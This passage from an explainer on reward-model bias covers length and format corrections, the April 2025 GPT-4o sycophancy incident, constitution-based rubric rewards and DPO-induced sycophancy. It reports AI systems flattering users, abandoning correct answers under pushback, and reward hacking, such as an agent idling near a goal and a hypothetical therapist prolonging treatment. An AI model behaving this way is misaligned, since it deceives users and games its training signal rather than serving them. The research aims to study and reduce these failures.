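Most of the selected features were in layers 1 to 3, which tend to encode surface properties of text. Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points on the Hard split, but fell by 5.1 on Easy and about 1 on Normal. The table shows results for two of these models, including the configurations that gained 10.3 and 13.2 points.

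| Reward model | Source of the features | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu, written pairs | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |
| Skywork | Skywork, written pairs | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| Skywork | Skywork, pairs from RM-Bench | 88.9 → 82.0 | 74.9 → 74.4 | 47.3 → 60.5 |
| Tulu | Skywork, written pairs | 91.9 → 54.2 | 73.8 → 63.4 | 33.9 → 62.3 |

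The 13.2-point gain in the third row was measured on RM-Bench, which also supplied the examples used to choose the features. The 10.3-point gain does not have this problem. The last row has the largest gain on Hard, but accuracy on Normal fell by 10.4 points, so the features borrowed from Skywork must also have carried information that Tulu used to judge content.

The researchers argue that sparse autoencoders are necessary because a simpler method failed. They averaged the difference between the Markdown and plain representations and subtracted it at each layer, after which Skywork scored 20.8% on Easy and 81.5% on Hard. They attribute this to entanglement, meaning that format and content share the same directions in the representation. But they subtracted the same vector from every response, including plain ones. In a linear model this would not change any rankings, so the collapse may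 only show that the shift produced representations unlike those the network was trained on. Removing each response's own component along the direction would have been a fairer comparison. Fein and colleagues did this for length, in the tests described earlier, and saw no such collapse.

*SteerRM* also corrected for a second style, politeness. Adding polite phrases to wrong answers cut Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. The researchers did not train a policy on any of the corrected rewards.

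### Setting neurons to their medians

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, work with individual neurons instead of sparse features. They name five in advance: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. On 500 examples, they find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with each one. When the reward model later scores a response, they replace those neurons' values m with their medians m*:

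ordinary gap = r(A, m(A)) − r(B, m(B))

corrected gap = r(A, m*) − r(B, m*)

The aim is to estimate what the scores would be if the two responses did not differ in these five respects. The researchers changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and 0.085% in a larger one, FsfairX. They then used each reward model to label training pairs, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on those pairs with DPO, and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

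| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Policy win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 40.2% | 44.5% |
| GRM, medians | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 50.1% | 41.9% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 46.9% | 44.0% |
| FsfairX, medians | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 39.5% |

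Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids a trade-off between accuracy on Easy and accuracy on Hard, but this seems to be mainly because it changes little. Accuracy on Hard rose by 1.9 points for GRM and fell by 0.8 for FsfairX, and the simple length penalty gave both models higher overall accuracy on RM-Bench than the method did. The policies seem to have improved, since both win rates rose. The reason is unclear for FsfairX, because the intervention barely affected how often its preferred answers were longer or had more bold text or exclamation marks than the rejected ones.

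The paper checks for side effects. With GRM's labels, the length penalty raised the average number of exclamation marks in a Gemma policy's answers from 0.50 to 0.66, a small sign of the bias substitution discussed earlier. With the medians, the average was 0.49. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by up to one point in three of four settings and fell slightly in the other.

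### When features share a direction

Suppose a representation has only two numbers. Each unit of accuracy adds (1, 0) to it and each unit of length adds (0.6, 0.8). A reward model that uses the first number as its score has a length bias, and there are two ways to remove it:

| Score | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 0.6 |
| First number, after deleting the length direction | 0.64 | 0 |
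| First number − 0.75 × second number | 1 | 0 |

Deleting the length direction removes the bias but also removes over a third of the weight on accuracy, because the two directions overlap. If the overlap were 0.9 instead of 0.6, accuracy would keep only 19% of its weight. A feature whose direction doesn't overlap with length, such as confident wording, would lose nothing, so it would count for more relative to accuracy. The method in the last row leaves length in the representation and changes how it affects the score.

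Fel and colleagues apply this kind of solution during training by penalising the squared change in a model's output when its representation moves along the unwanted direction. In one test, the background in photographs of birds predicted the species perfectly, so reweighting the examples could not have separated the two. Specifying the background's direction supplied the missing information, and accuracy reached its ceiling even on the hardest combinations of bird and background. The same approach reduced sycophancy in language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities, which suggests that overlap is not always a serious problem.

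Fel and colleagues found that removing a concept's direction may leave traces that can still be detected with a nonlinear calculation, and that further training can move the concept to a new direction. If the new direction also contributes to the model's accuracy, deleting it will make the model less accurate.

Sparse features reduce the overlap but don't eliminate it. One of the features *SteerRM* identified as Markdown responds to headings and code blocks, and its automatically generated description mentions software installation instructions. Setting this feature to zero may hide the markup from the reward model, but it may also hide some of the evidence that an answer contains the code the user wanted.

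### When length and format help the user

Even a perfect separation would leave open whether the score should ignore length. If a prompt asks for a detailed tutorial or a table, a counterfactually invariant reward model must give the same score when the tutorial is cut to two lines or the table is rewritten as a paragraph. The penalty from Wang and colleagues bins responses across all prompts, and *SteerRM* and the median method make the same edit for every prompt.

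In the last experiment, training on GRM's labels with a length penalty cut the average answer from 2,193 characters to 1,571. The raw win rate fell by 7 points, while the adjusted rate rose by 7. Some of the missing text may have been useful, but language models that judge answers also tend to favour long ones, so we can't tell from the win rates how much of it was.

A better requirement would depend on the prompt, so that length counts only where the user needs detail. Bu and colleagues' learned length weight already works this way, and rubric-based rewards can count format for some prompts and not others. Fel and colleagues have trained image classifiers to follow conditional rules about which concepts they may use. A reward model could follow similar rules, but someone would have to decide which requests call for a long answer, and the preference labels are a poor guide to that if annotators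 favour long answers for every prompt.

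## User approval and sycophancy: when the human label contains the proxy

In most of the cases so far, annotators judged roughly the right thing, but the reward model learned to predict their choices from the wrong feature. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts call for something else. It differs from those cases because people often do prefer an answer that agrees with them, so agreement influences the label and doesn't just correlate with it. This is an example of label bias, in which the recorded label differs systematically from the quantity it is supposed to measure.

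In the opening example, pairs in which the more accurate response was not the longer one were enough to determine the weights, 1 for accuracy and 0 for length. If the second feature is instead agreement with the user, and annotators give accuracy a weight of 1 and agreement a weight of 0.5, they pick a response that is better by 1 on both features 82% of the time. If the more accurate response is better by 1 on accuracy but worse by 1 on agreement, they pick it 62% of the time. Training on both kinds of pair gives w₁ + w₂ = 1.5 and w₁ − w₂ = 0.5, so the reward model learns weights of 1 and 0.5. These are exactly the annotators' weights, so more labels from the same people would give the same result. A reward model with the right weights, 1 and 0, would even score worse on held-out labels from these annotators.

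The theory behind tie training assumes that agreement alone would not sway annotators, but here they pick the more agreeable of two equally accurate responses 62% of the time. Replacing their choices with random labels would still help, but someone would first have to overrule the annotators and declare each pair a tie.

### How strong is the preference for agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowd-workers' choices. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the workers' choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made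 a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6%.

In a second experiment, crowd-workers read a user's misconception and chose between a truthful correction and a persuasive reply that confirmed the mistake. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so many of their errors probably came from being fooled rather than from enjoying agreement. Better fact-checking would reduce errors of the first kind, but it would not stop an annotator who knows the truth from preferring the flattering reply.

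The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured, but some kinds grew during reinforcement learning against it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) narrows the claim further by separating agreement with valid user claims from agreement with invalid ones. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how much each response agreed with it. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more than the other response, minus the share in which it agreed less.

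| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers playing the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement is strongest where agreement is least deserved, which looks like real label bias. HH-RLHF shows the opposite pattern. But even a dataset in which people reward only deserved agreement could mislead a reward model that cannot check the claims, because agreement would still predict the label. That would be an ordinary spurious correlation, and most datasets probably contain both problems to some degree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the labels they examined, so they did not measure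 how much sycophancy either problem produces.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, hypothetically, that the primary signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and user feedback adds 3. If feedback has 10% of the weight, a flattering reply earns 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6. At 30%, it earns +0.2, and training starts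 to reinforce flattery.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. No pre-release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive user signals, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial measured approval through ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because the new reward signal also measured approval, the trial was unlikely to detect a model that pleased people too much.

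By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good, and to giving expert testers' impressions more weight. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

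Neither account isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that putting a short profile of the user before the question raised undeserved agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Part of the problem can therefore arise after training, and changing the reward model would not directly address that part.

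### A reward with named parts

An ordinary reward model gives no direct view of how much it pays for agreement. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, build one that does, in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 converts Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave, into 329 rubric items. Each describes one behaviour and a scale for scoring it. The experiments use 89 of them, mostly those that varied enough between responses to be informative.
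2. The model that is to be trained scores candidate responses on every item.
3. The same model reads the whole constitution and ranks the candidates.
4. A statistical fit finds the weights that best explain the rankings.

The reward is a weighted sum, β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β₈₉g₈₉, where each g is an item's score and each β is its weight. The fit uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairwise comparisons to rankings.

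Sycophancy is hard to score from a response alone, because praise may be deserved. The grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new reply from the model, and compares it with the original reply. The original scores on the sycophancy item if its judgement is closer than the new reply's to what the user wants to hear, and on an item called performative independence if it is further away.

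The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, although the constitution that guided its rankings discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. No human annotators ranked these responses, so giving an AI judge an explicit principle does not guarantee that its rankings will follow that principle. The positive weight does not prove that sycophancy itself raised a response's rank with Gemma, because a feature's weight in such a fit also depends on how it varies with the other 88.

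Bhattacharjee and colleagues show one way an AI judge can acquire such an incentive. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and the rubric for social harmony included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Policies trained on rubrics that emphasised 20 such values gave undeserved agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for policies trained on rubrics that emphasised the opposite values. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to increase undeserved agreement, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

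Because the sycophancy item has its own weight, Gaebler and colleagues can change it directly:

new reward = fitted reward − β × σ × (sycophancy + performative independence)

β sets the strength of the penalty, and σ, the standard deviation of the fitted reward, puts the penalty on the same scale as the reward. A hypothetical example shows why the formula includes both items. A user says he loves his poem, which the model would have rated 3 out of 5 if he hadn't said so. In this example, β × σ is 0.5. Of the replies below, the grader gives the first a 2 for sycophancy and the last a 1 for performative independence.

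| Rating in the reply | Fitted reward | Sycophancy penalised | Both penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

With a penalty on sycophancy alone, the harshest reply wins, and the policy would learn to mark down whatever its users like.

For each training prompt, the researchers picked the candidate with the highest new reward and fine-tuned the model on those picks. They then asked the trained models to rate the same texts for users who said they liked them and users who said they disliked them. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. This held for arguments too, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. With the stronger penalties, the difference was smaller than in the other models tested, but it did not vanish. Gaebler and colleagues partly blame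 grading errors, since even with a huge penalty, the reward favours a sycophantic reply that the grader has scored as independent.

A model that rated everything 3 would also show no difference, so the measure needs to be paired with a test of rating quality. Scores on general knowledge and instruction-following did not fall consistently as the penalty grew, which is mildly reassuring. But the policies learned from fixed sets of candidates, and the researchers acknowledge that reinforcement learning against such a reward could still lead to reward hacking.

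*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a related correction that limits the policy. Among policies that agree with users no more than the model did before training, the correction selects the one closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would produce. If the limit applies to average agreement, this amounts to subtracting a multiple of agreement from the reward. Unlike the counterfactual score, a limit on all agreement also restricts agreement with users who are right, and it doesn't remove any sycophancy the starting model already had.

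### Sign constraints and missing features

The penalty requires someone to notice a bad weight. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version that prevents such weights in advance by ruling out negative weights for desirable behaviours and positive weights for undesirable ones. The rankings still determine how much each item counts. The results were qualitatively similar.

A sign constraint can stop the reward model from rewarding agreement directly, but it doesn't make the model penalize it. In the example with weights of 1 and 0.5, forbidding a positive weight on agreement would typically leave that weight at 0, so a policy would lose nothing by agreeing. The bias can also return through a correlated feature. If warm replies always agree with the user and warmth counts as desirable, the fit can move the whole 0.5 to warmth and reward exactly the same responses.

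A third option is to leave out the information that a bias depends on. Gaebler and colleagues tested this on gender bias rather than sycophancy. A model had to recommend either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men to a person with a female or male name. The rubric records whether the name changed the recommendation, but not which gender the change favoured, so no weight on that item can favour stereotypes.

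The researchers then corrupted the preference labels, changing up to 100% of the choices that went against the stereotype. Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models made increasingly stereotyped recommendations, about films as well as jobs. Policies trained with the rubric reward changed little, with or without sign constraints. The comparison favours the rubric somewhat, because it was fitted to 200 corrupted pairs and unchanged rankings from three other tasks, while the neural models were trained only on 400 corrupted pairs.

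This approach may not work as well for sycophancy. If developers removed the sycophancy item, the reward model could still favour praise or soft criticism through other items, and developers would lose the one weight that let them see the problem.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

A policy can become sycophantic even if no one prefers agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training data, abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it.

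Half of the DPO pairs came from a shortcut called delta learning. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response, on the assumption that the large model's answers are better. The large model is also 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped.

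Yet hardly any of the pairs show a model giving in to the user. Only 11 examples in the dataset involve a user correcting a fact, and none is sycophantic. The preferred responses endorsed the user's stance 5.9% of the time and the rejected ones 6.4%. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred in only 10.6% of cases. A rubric fitted to these pairs might well give sycophancy a substantial negative weight.

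Blank and colleagues explain the transfer through the reward implicit in DPO. If one model writes all the winners and another all the losers, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = log [p(y | preferred model) / p(y | rejected model)]

This reward favours whatever makes a response more typical of the large model, including tendencies that the training prompts never elicit. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the ratio also partly tracks differences in capability.

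Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples had little effect, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset. Using preferred and rejected responses from models with similar sycophancy rates should work better. In line with this, pairs drawn from a pool of 23 models and judged by GPT-4.1 raised sycophancy by less than half as much as the full dataset. The evidence covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one multiple-choice test.

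### Vegetables as a means and as an end

A correct label can also mislead a reward model that infers the wrong reason for it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, an assistant that infers she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

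A state's reward is how good it is in itself, while its value includes what it is expected to lead to. Standard reward learning assumes that people compare the rewards in two short recordings. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of the state where each recording ends. They prove that if the recordings are single steps from the same starting point, and comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Longer recordings give a mixture of reward and value.

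Rewarding a state even slightly for leading to a goal can be disastrous. Suppose a world has three states. A waiting state gives 0 and lasts 98 steps on average, a preparatory state gives −1, and a goal state gives 100 and returns the agent to waiting. A full loop takes about 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. If the learned reward instead gives the preparatory state 5 because it leads to the goal, the loop earns 105 per 100 steps, but staying in the preparatory state earns 5 at every step. An agent that maximizes the learned reward will stay there forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

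An agent in the video game Montezuma's Revenge behaved similarly. It stayed on a ladder that led towards a key because its learned reward was high near the top. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on people's choices between therapy transcripts. Resisting a compulsion for a minute is a step towards recovery, so transcripts showing this score well. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist gets the most reward by prompting one-minute successes indefinitely. Their theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state world, and it is not known how often the problem arises elsewhere.

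The thumbs-up signal has nearly the opposite fault. Alice considers later consequences when she chooses, and the learner wrongly attributes her choice to immediate enjoyment, whereas a user who rates a flattering reply may not consider the consequences at all. Asking users to consider later consequences when they rate replies could therefore reduce sycophancy, but it could also give the reward model more chances to mistake things users value only as a means for things they value in themselves.

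### Who decides that a preference is an error?

Correcting a length bias can bring a reward model closer to what its annotators wanted, but reducing sycophancy can mean going against their preferences, which requires evidence other than their approval.

Even in the easiest cases, where facts can settle the question, a model should sometimes defer to the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats deference to users as part of a useful general ability to revise answers when new information arrives. On this view, sycophancy means giving the user's word too much weight, and training it away risks making a model less responsive to context in general. For example, a reward that penalised every change of answer would also penalise a model for accepting a valid correction.

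The counterfactual test can be applied to poems even though no fact settles how good a poem is, because it requires only that the rating stay the same whether or not the user likes the poem. Someone still has to decide which information is irrelevant to a given task. For example, a user's taste should affect which poem a model suggests for his wedding, but not how it marks a mathematical proof.

Researchers can study how personal advice affects people after they receive it. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic models more highly and trusted them more. The same models made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. These effects on conflict are stronger evidence of an error than a developer's distaste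 for flattery, because users probably did not consider them when giving their ratings.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also consider the other people a response would affect. Their method has a model list those people, simulate whether each would veto a response, and train on pairs in which a response that nobody vetoes beats one that somebody does. The vetoes are still a model's guesses about what absent people would say. Averaged over four models, endorsement of users' plans to cause harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. On Reddit posts where the top-rated reply judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models excused the poster 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. That verdict is also a form of approval, though it comes from outsiders. A further test avoids relying on it by telling the same conflict from both sides, and the share of cases in which a model excused both narrators fell from 62.9% to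 26.6%.

Developers can also appeal to a written standard, as OpenAI did with its Model Spec and Gaebler and colleagues did with Claude's constitution. Companies wrote both documents, and Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that an interpretable reward does not settle whose values it should contain. OpenAI said after the rollback that it was exploring democratic input into ChatGPT's default behaviour. The results would depend heavily on how people were asked, because those who click thumbs-up on flattery may still say they want an assistant to tell them when they are wrong.
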